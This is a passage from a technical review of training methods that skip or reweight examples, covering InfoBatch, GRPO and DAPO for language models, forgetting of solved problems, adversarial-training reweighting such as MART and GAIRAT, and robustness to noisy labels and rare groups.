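InfoBatch makes fewer updates per epoch, but they are larger on average. Qin and colleagues note that it matches ordinary training only if the learning rate and the share of dropped examples are not too high. They return to the full data for the last eighth of training. They report savings of 40% on CIFAR and ImageNet, and 20% when fine-tuning the language model LLaMA to follow instructions, with no loss of accuracy.

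Shoeb and colleagues compared these methods using the same code to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their version of instance-dependent early stopping sets δ from the random fluctuation in the losses and skips an example only after it has passed the test in 15 consecutive epochs.

| Method | Test accuracy | Backward passes skipped | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.03% | 0% | 0% |
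| Yuan and colleagues' rule | 94.85% | 49.0% | 32.7% |
| Shoeb and colleagues' rule | 94.85% | 53.6% | 35.7% |
| InfoBatch | 94.32% | 38.9% | 38.9% |
| Selective-Backprop | 93.31% | 66.7% | not given |

InfoBatch skips the fewest backward passes in the table but saves more computation than either version of early stopping, because it skips the forward pass too. It lost 0.7 points of accuracy here, so it does not preserve accuracy in every set-up.

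Shoeb and colleagues compared accuracy after 20% to 30% of the full training computation and found that InfoBatch led their own method by 2.5 to 4.3 points. Part of this lead may come from the learning rate, which fell every epoch. InfoBatch completes more epochs with the same computation, so its learning rate was lower at the time of the comparison.

### Whether skipped examples stay correct

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) define a forgetting event as an update after which the network misclassifies an example it had just got right. They call an example unforgettable if the network learns it at some point and never gets it wrong again. This label describes examples the network continues to train on, so the network might forget them if training skipped them, even though they seem the safest to skip.

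Yuan and colleagues followed the first 5% of examples that their rule dropped on CIFAR-10. The network classified all of them correctly at epoch 50 and at the end of training, and 99.98% of them at epoch 100. However, these examples had returned to training an average of 13 times, and one had returned 26 times, so the network was still training on them occasionally.

The method resumes training on an example when its loss becomes unsteady. This can happen well before the network gets the example wrong, which is when pure mistake gating would resume training on it. Jiang and colleagues also saw the ranking of individual images fluctuate more under Selective-Backprop than in ordinary training, so they base selection on a fresh forward pass.

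Removing examples permanently lowers accuracy more clearly. Qin and colleagues list results for networks trained without the examples that an earlier run had forgotten least. With 30% of CIFAR-10 removed, accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 94.6% after random removal and 95.6% with the full data. With 70% removed, accuracy was 91.7%, compared with 90.2% after random removal. Removing the least-forgotten examples therefore reduces accuracy somewhat less than removing random ones, but those examples still contribute to accuracy on new images.

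Small gradients may explain why. In Shoeb and colleagues' experiments, examples that passed the test had gradients about 30 times smaller on average than the rest, and by the end of training their rule was skipping 87% of the data. If the gradients within each group all pointed the same way, the skipped examples would still supply almost a fifth of the total. But the gradients may partly cancel, and Shoeb and colleagues did not measure their sum.

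### When skipping costs accuracy

Skipping examples reduces accuracy least when the data contain many similar ones. This would explain why Selective-Backprop sped up training so much more on SVHN than on CIFAR-100. Shoeb and colleagues' rule shows the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, it skipped slightly more than half of the backward passes for three convolutional networks and lost no more than 0.2 points of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it skipped 58% and lost 0.87 points. Yuan and colleagues' more cautious rule skipped 18% on CIFAR-100 and lost 0.1 points.

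The type of network may also matter. Small vision transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about how images are structured, lost 0.36 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.69 on CIFAR-100, even though Shoeb and colleagues' rule skipped only about a quarter of the backward passes.

Waiting longer before dropping an example reduces the loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 95.08% accuracy. Dropping examples after a single epoch below the threshold skipped 67% of backward passes and gave 94.55%, while waiting for 30 epochs skipped 44% and gave 94.87%.

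Skipping is hardest to justify when a network processes each example only once. Kaddour and colleagues trained BERT on less than one pass through a large collection of web text. InfoBatch and instance-dependent early stopping can't work in that setting, because they rely on an example's loss in earlier epochs. Selective-Backprop can, but it has to run the model on new text to measure how easy it is, which already takes a third of the computation needed to learn from it.

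## Language models trained on problems they sometimes fail

Many language models learn mathematics and programming by attempting problems whose answers a program can check. A widely used version of this training skips every problem that the model solves on all its attempts. This skipping follows from the arithmetic of the update, whereas in selective training with labelled data, programmers add a rule to skip easy examples.

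### Comparing each answer with its group

The method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). According to *OR Else* (2026), it was introduced with the model DeepSeekMath and later used at larger scale for DeepSeek-R1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, choosing its words partly at random, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets an "advantage":

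advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and seven are right. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is √7/8, or about 0.331. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.125/0.331 = +0.38, and the wrong one gets −0.875/0.331 = −2.65. If all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives 0/0. Standard implementations then set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, so the problem provides no gradient.

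| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | – |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

If a model solves a problem seven times in eight, its most common answer is correct, so the perceptron rule would not change the weights. GRPO still updates them, like the margin perceptron, which also trains on correct answers that are too close to the decision boundary.

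GRPO skips a problem when all the model's answers to it get the same mark, which depends partly on chance. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that G independent answers all get the same mark is p^G + (1 − p)^G. A problem with a 90% solve rate is skipped 43% of the time with eight answers and 19% of the time with 16. Generating more answers per problem therefore acts like requiring a larger margin, because the model trains more often on problems it already usually solves.

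A model can pass this test just by scaling up its scores, as it can with a required score margin. Its highest-scoring tokens stay the same but become more likely, so it may go from solving a problem seven times in eight to solving it every time.

GRPO differs most from the perceptron on problems that the model never solves. The perceptron would update on them, because the label gives the right class. GRPO has only the rewards, which are all equal when every answer is wrong, so subtracting their mean leaves no signal to train on. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracked 901 problems through five training runs with eight answers per problem. GRPO skipped problems labelled "easy" 21% of the times they came up, and those labelled "unlearnable" 68% of the time.

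### Replacing problems that provide no gradient

As a model improves, it solves a larger share of problems on all of its attempts, so fewer problems in each batch affect the weights and the gradient becomes noisier. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with dynamic sampling, which discards problems whose answers are all right or all wrong and draws new ones until the batch is full.

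They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 16 answers per problem. They tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and averaged its accuracy over 32 attempts. They added their changes one at a time.

| Training | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38% |
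| + penalise very long answers gradually | 41% |
| + give every token equal weight, however long its answer | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

The last step brought the largest gain, which came from replacing problems that give no gradient. This isn't evidence that skipping solved problems helps, because plain GRPO already gets no gradient from them. If all the answers to each of 200 problems in a batch of 512 get the same mark, plain GRPO learns from the other 312 problems, while DAPO replaces the 200 and learns from 512.

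Finding replacements requires the model to write more answers. Yu and colleagues found that this barely affected total training time, because the time per step depends mostly on the longest answers and the model needed fewer steps. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the extra computation as heavy and instead predicts each problem's difficulty before the model writes anything. GRESO, one of several methods surveyed in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026), skips a problem with a probability that rises each time the model's answers to it all get the same mark.

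The accuracy gain does not appear in every experiment. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling improved the training objective but not task accuracy. Its explanation is that the filter can remove a problem's right answers and leave the wrong ones. That doesn't describe DAPO's filter, which keeps or discards all the answers to a problem together. In *Prompt replay* (2026), reusing problems with mixed results sped up early training, but accuracy eventually levelled off at about the same point as in ordinary training.

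*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that DAPO concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 answers will contain no right answer, so DAPO usually discards the problem, even though the model could learn from the occasional success. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reuses skipped problems by adjusting how randomly the model chooses its words, which can again produce groups with both right and wrong answers.

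### Learning only from wrong answers

When a model gets some answers to a problem right and others wrong, GRPO trains on both. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested a rule closer to pure mistake gating. It makes each wrong answer less likely and ignores the right ones. Unlike GRPO, it still updates the model when every answer to a problem is wrong.

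Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with eight answers per problem. The table gives the percentage of test problems the model solved on one attempt and at least once in 256 attempts. For the last row, training gave right answers a tenth of the weight of wrong ones.

| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC23, 1 | AMC23, 256 |
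|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Both, right × 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

With one attempt per problem, training only on wrong answers scored within a percentage point of GRPO on all three tests. With 256 attempts it did better than GRPO, but by only one problem on AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, and one on AMC23, which has 40. Training only on right answers improved accuracy on one attempt, but the model then solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than it had before training. With a second model, Qwen3-4B, training on wrong answers again matched GRPO on MATH (94.0% on one attempt, against 93.9% for GRPO), while training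 on right answers did not improve the model.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how each update changes the scores of the tokens the model didn't choose. Suppose the next token is "6" with probability 0.5, "7" with probability 0.3 and "2" with probability 0.15, and that both "7" and "2" can lead to a right answer. In their simplified loss, the gradient on the chosen token's score has size p(1 − p), where p is that token's probability, and the gradient on any other token's score has size p times that other token's probability, with the opposite sign. If the model chooses "6" and gets the problem wrong, the score of "6" falls by 0.25, while the score of "7" rises by 0.15 and that of "2" by 0.075. If it chooses "7" and gets the problem right, the score of "7" rises by 0.21, but that of "2" falls by 0.045 even though "2" could also have worked. Repeated rewards therefore concentrate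 probability on solutions the model has already found. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also attributes most of the loss of variety to tokens with positive advantages.

Like the perceptron rule, the wrong-answer rule stops updating the model on a problem once the model stops making mistakes on it. Zhu and colleagues see this as protection against overfitting. But a multiclass perceptron also raises the right class's score on each mistake, whereas the wrong-answer rule only lowers the wrong answer's probability, which the model then redistributes among other answers. This works best if the model already gives the right answer a reasonable probability. Both models came from the Qwen family, which is known for strong mathematical reasoning.

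Accuracy also fell noticeably after hundreds of updates when models learned only from wrong answers. This did not happen when right answers kept a tenth of their usual weight, so some training on right answers seems to have been necessary for stability.

### Forgetting solved problems

A model can lose the ability to solve a problem it now skips, because updates on other problems change the same weights. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, saved eight versions of Qwen2.5-7B during GRPO training and tested each on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. The final version solved 39.7% of the problems, but at least one version solved 58.7%, so 19.0% were solved by an earlier version and not by the final one. This figure was still 15.7% when the model learned from worked solutions instead, without skipping the problems it could already solve.

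Part of this loss comes from lucky guesses. The largest losses, 39% to 56%, were on GPQA, which has four choices per question, so eight versions guessing independently would get 90% of the questions right at least once.

Luck also affects two measurements on training problems. Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPO*, retested problems that a model had solved in all 16 attempts, after one more training step. Accuracy had dropped to about 95%. However, a model that solves a problem 95% of the time will get it right in all 16 attempts 44% of the time, so some of that drop would appear even if the model hadn't changed. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, retested previously solved problems 1,275 times, with eight answers each time, and got a mix of right and wrong answers in 269 cases, or 21%. A constant solve rate of 97% would give mixed results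 22% of the time.

A controlled comparison by Qin, Yang and colleagues is better evidence of forgetting. Starting from the same saved model, they returned to a set of solved problems either immediately or after a delay of 5 to 40 steps. The delayed group fell further behind as the delay grew. Both groups contained the same problems, so luck in choosing them can't explain the gap.

Their remedy, ReMind, keeps a queue of solved problems and uses them for about 2% of training. The model writes new answers to each problem. If all are right, the problem leaves the queue without providing a gradient. If some are wrong, GRPO trains on the problem and it returns to the queue. Adding the queue raised average accuracy on eight tests of reasoning about images from 60.3% to 64.1% with GRPO, and from 61.0% to 64.5% with DAPO.

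Much of this gain came from repeating old problems, which the model otherwise saw only once in these runs. Repeating randomly chosen earlier problems, solved or not, gave 62.9%, and choosing randomly among solved ones gave 62.4%. Pure mistake gating resumes training on any example the network gets wrong again, but a filter that permanently removes solved problems cannot. POLARIS, another method in the *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum* survey, removes problems with a solve rate above 90% at the end of each training stage.

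### Training on past successes

Skipping solved problems does not appear to be the only cause of forgetting. In one test, adding fully solved problems to the training data made little difference, while the order of the data mattered far more. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, collected right answers from GRPO runs and trained new copies of the starting models on them, either in their original order or shuffled. They measured forgetting as the gap between a model's best and final solve rates on each problem, averaged over all problems. For Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, the gap was 7.9 percentage points in the original order and 3.6 when shuffled. The training data for these results left out problems the model had solved on every attempt. Including them changed the gaps only to 8.1 and 3.5 points.

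Training on past successes can still help. Liao and colleagues added a penalty that applies only to problems the model solves every time. The penalty is zero while a token's probability stays within about 1% of its value before the update, and grows as the probability moves further away. Removing this penalty from their full method lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 44.6% to 40.4% on AIME 2024 and from 33.3% to 31.7% on AIME 2025.

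Shen and colleagues instead stored correct answers and trained on some of them alongside each GRPO batch, favouring problems with low recent solve rates. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Task and model | Attempts | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 1 | 23.7 | 34.4 | 41.3 |
| | 64 | 77.3 | 68.8 | 75.5 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 12.3 | 19.7 | 19.9 |
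| | 64 | 60.2 | 42.7 | 57.8 |
| Programming, Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 32.2 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| | 64 | 84.8 | 70.3 | 83.7 |
| Letter-for-digit puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 1 | 0.4 | 31.8 | 58.6 |
| | 64 | 22.4 | 31.8 | 59.4 |

On mathematics and programming, models trained with GRPO solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 64 attempts. Using stored answers recovered most of that loss. This recovery seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that rewarding right answers reduces variety. A likely explanation is that ordinary rewards reinforce whatever the model currently writes most often, while the stored answers include older solutions and give more weight to problems the model rarely solves.

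On the letter puzzles, GRPO ran out of problems to learn from. After ordinary training, the model solved 31.8% of the test puzzles whether it had one attempt or 64, so it solved each puzzle either almost every time or not at all. On the training puzzles, the share with mixed results had fallen to almost zero, and learning stopped within about 150 steps. A perceptron would have kept updating on the puzzles it got wrong, but GRPO could not because the model no longer produced any right answers to compare with the wrong ones.

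Solving a problem on every attempt is also weak evidence that a model is robust to changed inputs, because the repeated attempts vary the model's choice of words but not the problem. These experiments measured accuracy, variety and forgetting on standard problems. They did not compare the models' answers before and after small changes to a problem, such as new names or an irrelevant sentence, so it is unknown whether skipping solved problems makes a language model less robust to them.

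## Tests of robustness to attacks, wrong labels and rare groups

A classifier can be fragile in several ways. Its answers may change when someone alters an input slightly. A few wrong labels in the training data may move its decision boundary a long way. It may be accurate on average but fail on a rare kind of case, which matters if such cases become common. Its probabilities may also be a poor guide to when it is wrong, even if it is usually right.

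Concentrating training on mistakes can make a network more accurate on rare groups but can also increase the harm done by wrong labels, because an example that the network keeps getting wrong may belong to a rare group or may simply be mislabelled.

### Attacks on the input

Tests of adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10 usually let the attacker change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, so the whole change has a length of at most (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74. If an image's geometric margin is larger than that, no such attack can succeed. A smaller margin may still be enough, because the attacker can't move the image that far in every direction.

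Pure mistake gating can leave the boundary very close to the training examples, so it should do badly in these tests. But nobody appears to have published an attack on a network trained this way, so Pache and van Rossum's view that small input changes can flip its answers remains a prediction. The nearest evidence comes from adversarial training, in which a program alters the images at each training step to make the network misclassify them, usually with ten steps of PGD, and the network learns to classify the altered images correctly.

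Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, tested whether the images a network gets wrong before any attack affect its robustness differently from those it gets right. They trained a network adversarially until it classified 87% of the unaltered training images correctly. They then retrained it twice, each time leaving a different 13% of the images unattacked. Robust accuracy, the share of attacked test images classified correctly, fell sharply when the unattacked images were ones the network had got wrong, but only slightly when they were ones it had got right.

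However, the pattern reversed when they used a weak one-step attack on one group instead of no attack. The weak attack hardly lowered robustness when they used it on the misclassified images, but it did when they used it on the correctly classified ones. The network could therefore still learn from images it already classified correctly, provided that the attack on them was strong.

Their method, MART, has the loss

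attacked-image loss + λ(1 − p) × change in output.

Here p is the probability of the correct class on the unaltered image, and the last term measures how far the attack shifts the network's probabilities. An image with p = 0.2 gets eight times as much weight in that term as one with p = 0.9. But the first term applies in full to every image, so MART, unlike mistake gating, also trains on images the network already classifies correctly. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, MART raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 47.6% to 55.6%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 84.4% to 83.1%.

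Later tests with AutoAttack, a stronger attack than PGD, reduced this lead. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compares several methods trained in the same set-up under both attacks. According to *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers, AutoAttack lowers almost all published robustness figures. The table gives average accuracy over five runs with a large ResNet.

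| Method | Unaltered images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.8% | 49.4% | 48.5% |
| TRADES | 86.4% | 54.9% | 53.4% |
| MART | 84.8% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| GAIRAT | 86.3% | 58.7% | 40.3% |
| MAIL | 84.8% | 58.9% | 47.1% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 84.0% | 57.4% | 53.9% |

MART's lead over standard adversarial training fell from 6.2 points under PGD to 2.9 under AutoAttack. TRADES also penalises changes in the output, but it weights every image equally, whether or not the network classifies it correctly. TRADES beat MART by 2 points under AutoAttack, although MART was 0.3 points ahead with the smaller ResNet-18. The penalty therefore seems to matter more than focusing it on mistakes, but removing the factor (1 − p) from MART lowered its robustness.

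### Nearly skipping the safe images

GAIRAT comes much closer to mistake gating. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, argued that fitting attacked images uses so much of a network's capacity that training should favour images near the boundary. They estimated each image's distance from the boundary by κ, the number of PGD steps it takes to cause an error, out of a maximum of K. The weight of the image is

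½[1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))].

With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image that the network gets wrong before any attack has a weight of almost exactly 1. An image that lasts five attack steps has a weight of 0.5, and one that lasts all ten has a weight of about 0.00005. In effect, this is mistake gating in which an answer counts as right only if it survives an attack. The gating starts after an initial period in which all images have equal weight.

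GAIRAT's accuracy in the table is high under PGD, at 58.7%, but falls to 40.3% under AutoAttack, 8 points below standard adversarial training. With a ResNet-18, GAIRAT's accuracy fell from 54.8% to 33.4%, while that of standard adversarial training fell only from 48.9% to 44.9%. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a simpler attack that multiplies the network's scores by a constant before calculating the loss. This rescaling alone cut GAIRAT's accuracy from 55% to 44%. Van den Beemt and colleagues used a similar rescaling to expose false robustness in networks trained for a very long time.

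One explanation is that κ measures distance poorly. Wang, Liu and colleagues found an image on which ordinary PGD made no progress after its 14th step, so the image counted as safe, but a slightly better attack succeeded at step 15. Their method, MAIL, replaces κ with the probability of the correct class minus that of the most probable wrong class. This recovered much of the lost robustness, but MAIL still did worse than standard adversarial training under AutoAttack.

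*Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) suggests the other explanation, that these methods take too much weight away from the safer images. The last row of the table fits this explanation. In that version, the weights affect only the penalty on changed outputs, and every unaltered image keeps its full weight in the rest of the loss. Of the two MAIL versions in the table, only this one beat standard training under AutoAttack, and it scored half a point higher than plain TRADES.

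Extra training data can hide the problem. *Initial Query*, a web page that reproduces the RobustBench ranking, lists a GAIRAT network trained with additional images at 59.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a slightly smaller limit on the attack. According to the RobustBench software page, an earlier method that also used additional images, but didn't give more weight to images near the boundary, scored 59.53%, so the weighting made almost no difference even with the extra data.

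### Removing the easiest or the hardest images

A more direct test is to remove the images that a network nearly always gets right. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. They then removed either the 10,000 most often misclassified or the 10,000 least often misclassified, and continued adversarial training on the rest.

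| Images removed | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Pure gating would skip the easiest images most often. Removing them lowered robustness by 2 points but had no visible effect on ordinary accuracy.

Training only on hard images greatly reduced robustness under adversarial training. Networks trained this way on the 10,000 hardest images had a robust accuracy of 8.7%, below the 10% expected from guessing, compared with 39.6% for the 10,000 easiest. With standard training, accuracy on unaltered test images was almost the same for the hardest images (77.6%) and the easiest (78.5%).

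Lee and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. A network could reach 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images if it trained on them, but only about 0% if it didn't, so training on the other images hadn't helped with these. In their account, the network fits hard images with features that work on unaltered inputs but that an attacker can easily reverse.

This seems to conflict with the MART experiments, in which the misclassified images mattered most. But Wang, Zou and colleagues left those images in the training set without attacking them, while Lee and colleagues removed them. An unattacked hard image can still teach the network to rely on features that an attacker can reverse. MART's extra term also penalises unstable outputs rather than incorrect ones, so it doesn't force the network to memorise difficult labels. *A3T* (2022) uses milder attacks on misclassified images to reduce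 their influence on the boundary.

Removing hard images improved robust accuracy only until about 20% of the images were gone, after which accuracy declined. The benefit was smaller when training used weaker attacks. None of these networks used pure mistake gating, and all trained on attacked images, so the size of the effect in an ordinary gated network is still unknown.

### Why wrong labels attract updates

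Suppose 100 of 1,000 training examples have wrong labels, and a network predicts the true class of each example 90% of the time. With ten classes, its predictions differ from about 99 of the wrong labels. It also misclassifies 90 of the 900 correctly labelled examples. A rule that updates only on mistakes therefore trains on 189 examples, more than half of them wrongly labelled. As the network improves, it misclassifies fewer of the correctly labelled examples, but its predictions still differ from nearly all the wrong labels, so the wrong labels account for a growing share of the updates.

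As with the mislabelled 7 in MNIST, correctly labelled examples counteract a wrong label only once the network gets them wrong. Suppose that many copies of one input appear in random order, 10% of them with the wrong label, and that no other example affects its score. While the score is on the correct side of zero, a perceptron updates only on the wrong labels. Once one of these updates moves the score across zero, the perceptron updates only on the right labels until the score moves back. If all updates are the same size, the score is on the correct side 90% of the time, so a training run that stops at a random moment has a 10% chance of producing a perceptron that misclassifies the input.

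Requiring a margin of one step reduces this chance to about 1.2%. Correctly labelled examples then keep raising the score until it is at least one step above zero, so it usually takes two wrong labels close together to change the answer. Voting also helps, because weights that give the right answer tend to last much longer than weights that give the wrong one.

Khardon and Wachman (2007), in *Noise Tolerant Variants of the Perceptron Algorithm*, compared such remedies on artificial and real data. They tried a margin, voting, a cap on the number of updates from any one example, and a rule that makes an example less likely to cause an update after the perceptron gets it wrong. This last rule is the reverse of memorised mistake gating, in which a mistake leads to more training on the same example. The table gives accuracy on artificial data with 600 examples and 50 input numbers.

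| Labels flipped | Perceptron | With margin | Capped updates | Fewer updates after a mistake | Voted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 96.1% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| 5% | 81.7% | 89.4% | 89.5% | 87.0% | 87.5% |
| 10% | 77.8% | 84.6% | 85.1% | 81.9% | 81.6% |
| 15% | 71.2% | 81.6% | 80.6% | 79.9% | 75.6% |
| 25% | 59.9% | 70.7% | 70.7% | 68.2% | 68.0% |

The plain perceptron lost nearly 14 points when 5% of the labels were flipped. The flips also affected the test examples, so the best expected score in that row is about 95%.

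The figures for the first three remedies are optimistic because Khardon and Wachman picked the best setting after seeing the results. When they chose settings from the training data alone, the margin gave 87.7% with 5% noise and the cap gave 87.2%. Voting, which has no settings to choose, gave 87.5%.

On real data, the margin and voting again did about equally well. After one pass through MNIST, the plain perceptron was 85.2% accurate, the margin 89.2% and voting 90.2%. The remedies also made results more consistent. On a census data set with 20,000 training examples, the perceptron averaged 76.5% with a standard deviation of 11.1 points between runs, while voting averaged 84.5% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

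Khardon and Wachman were surprised by how well the margin worked, since nobody had designed it for noisy labels and no theorem predicted the result. The exact calculations for large perceptrons are consistent with it, however, because a larger margin brings the rule closer to Hebb's rule, which tolerates flipped labels. But an algorithm that updates exactly once on every example, as Hebb's rule does, did worse than the other methods on these data.

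*Learning Linear Threshold Functions in the Presence of Classification Noise* repairs the perceptron in a different way, with each update adding a weighted average of several misclassified examples plus a correction vector. The paper proves that this modified perceptron can learn from randomly flipped labels in a reasonable amount of time, provided that no example is too close to the true boundary.

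Rimer and Martinez argue that CB1 limits an outlier's influence by stopping early. This makes sense for a network flexible enough to change its decision boundary only around the outlier. A linear classifier can't do this, so every correction for a wrong label also moves the boundary for many other examples. The perceptron experiments therefore limit the argument to networks that can fit an outlier without changing how they classify nearby examples, rather than refuting it.

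### Training on the examples with the lowest loss

The opposite strategy is to skip the examples with the highest losses, on the grounds that many of them have wrong labels. Networks learn typical examples quickly and irregular ones slowly, so mislabelled examples stand out for a while by their high losses. The network may memorise them later, so the strategy depends on when it is applied.

In the case with 1,000 labels, dropping every example where the network's prediction differs from the label leaves 811. Only about one of those has a wrong label, compared with 100 in the full set. Training on the mistakes alone would instead raise the share of wrong labels from 10% to 52%. But dropping the mistakes also removes 90 correctly labelled examples, which are the ones the network most needs to learn. If they all belong to one rare group, the network may never learn to recognise it.

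Lee and colleagues put random labels on either the 5,000 easiest or the 5,000 hardest images before adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered images fell in both cases. Robust accuracy fell steadily when the easy images had wrong labels, but hardly changed when the hard ones did. The network was memorising the hard images anyway, so their true labels had contributed little to its robustness.

Recent methods try to learn how much weight to give each kind of example instead of always favouring high or low losses. *LiLAW* (2025) adjusts three numbers during training, which set the weights of easy, moderate and hard examples. The resulting weights also help to find wrong labels. In its review of earlier work, *DataFlex* (2026) covers methods for language models that give more weight to text with a high loss, and older methods from other fields that give less weight to wrongly labelled examples.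 Whether to raise or lower an example's weight depends on why its loss is high, which can't be determined from the loss alone.

### Early mistakes and rare groups

A network can be accurate on average by relying on a shortcut. In the Waterbirds data set, most waterbirds are pictured against water and most landbirds against land. A network can therefore classify most of the pictures correctly from the background alone, but it then fails on waterbirds photographed on land, which make up only 1.2% of the training pictures.

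Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used early mistakes to find such cases. They first trained a network briefly and listed the training examples it got wrong. They then trained a second network on all the data, repeating the listed examples many times. The first network's training has to stop early because the network would otherwise fit every example, leaving the list empty.

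On Waterbirds, the list contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, and they made up 19.1% of its entries. The list therefore held about 5.5% of the training set. If each listed picture appears 50 times, waterbirds on land rise from 1.2% of the training images to about 14%. The background then predicts the label much less reliably, so the second network is more likely to learn what the birds look like.

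The table gives accuracy on the group that each method handles worst, with average accuracy in brackets. CelebA is a hair-colour task with few blond men, similar to the one where spectral decoupling helped. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and negation words are the shortcut. In CivilComments, the task is to judge whether an online comment is toxic, and mentions of particular demographic groups are misleading clues.

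| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.6% (97.3%) | 47.2% (95.6%) | 67.9% (82.4%) | 57.4% (92.6%) |
| Current highest losses only | 75.9% (96.0%) | 64.4% (82.5%) | 68.0% (82.0%) | 60.5% (92.5%) |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% (93.3%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 69.3% (91.1%) |
| With group labels for all training data | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

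Just Train Twice closed about three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and a method that uses the group label of every training example, but it lowered average accuracy on all four tasks.

The second row is closer to mistake gating. It trains only on the examples with the highest losses at each moment and ignores the rest, and it helped much less. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among the examples it selected swung between 1% and 10% during training. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem when they updated their own list as the second network learned. Accuracy on the worst group was 88.6% when they updated the list every 50 epochs but 77.1% when they did so every 10. Pure mistake gating in effect makes a new list at every step, so it can't count on the same benefit. (It did reduce interference from common classes in Pache and van Rossum's test with unbalanced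 data.)

Mistakes seem to help here more by identifying the right groups than by picking out particular examples. When Liu and colleagues replaced every picture on the list of mistakes with a random one from the same group, accuracy on the worst group fell by only 0.7 points. The method may also be vulnerable to wrong labels. If 5% of the Waterbirds labels were wrong, nearly all of those pictures would join the list, which otherwise holds about 5.5% of the data. Almost half of the repeated examples would then have wrong labels.

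The method also needs some group labels. Liu and colleagues chose the length of the first stage and the number of repeats by measuring the worst group's accuracy on a separate validation set with group labels. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below the figures for ordinary training in the table. A small labelled set can be enough, as the method still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled pictures, though accuracy fell to 76.0% with half as many.

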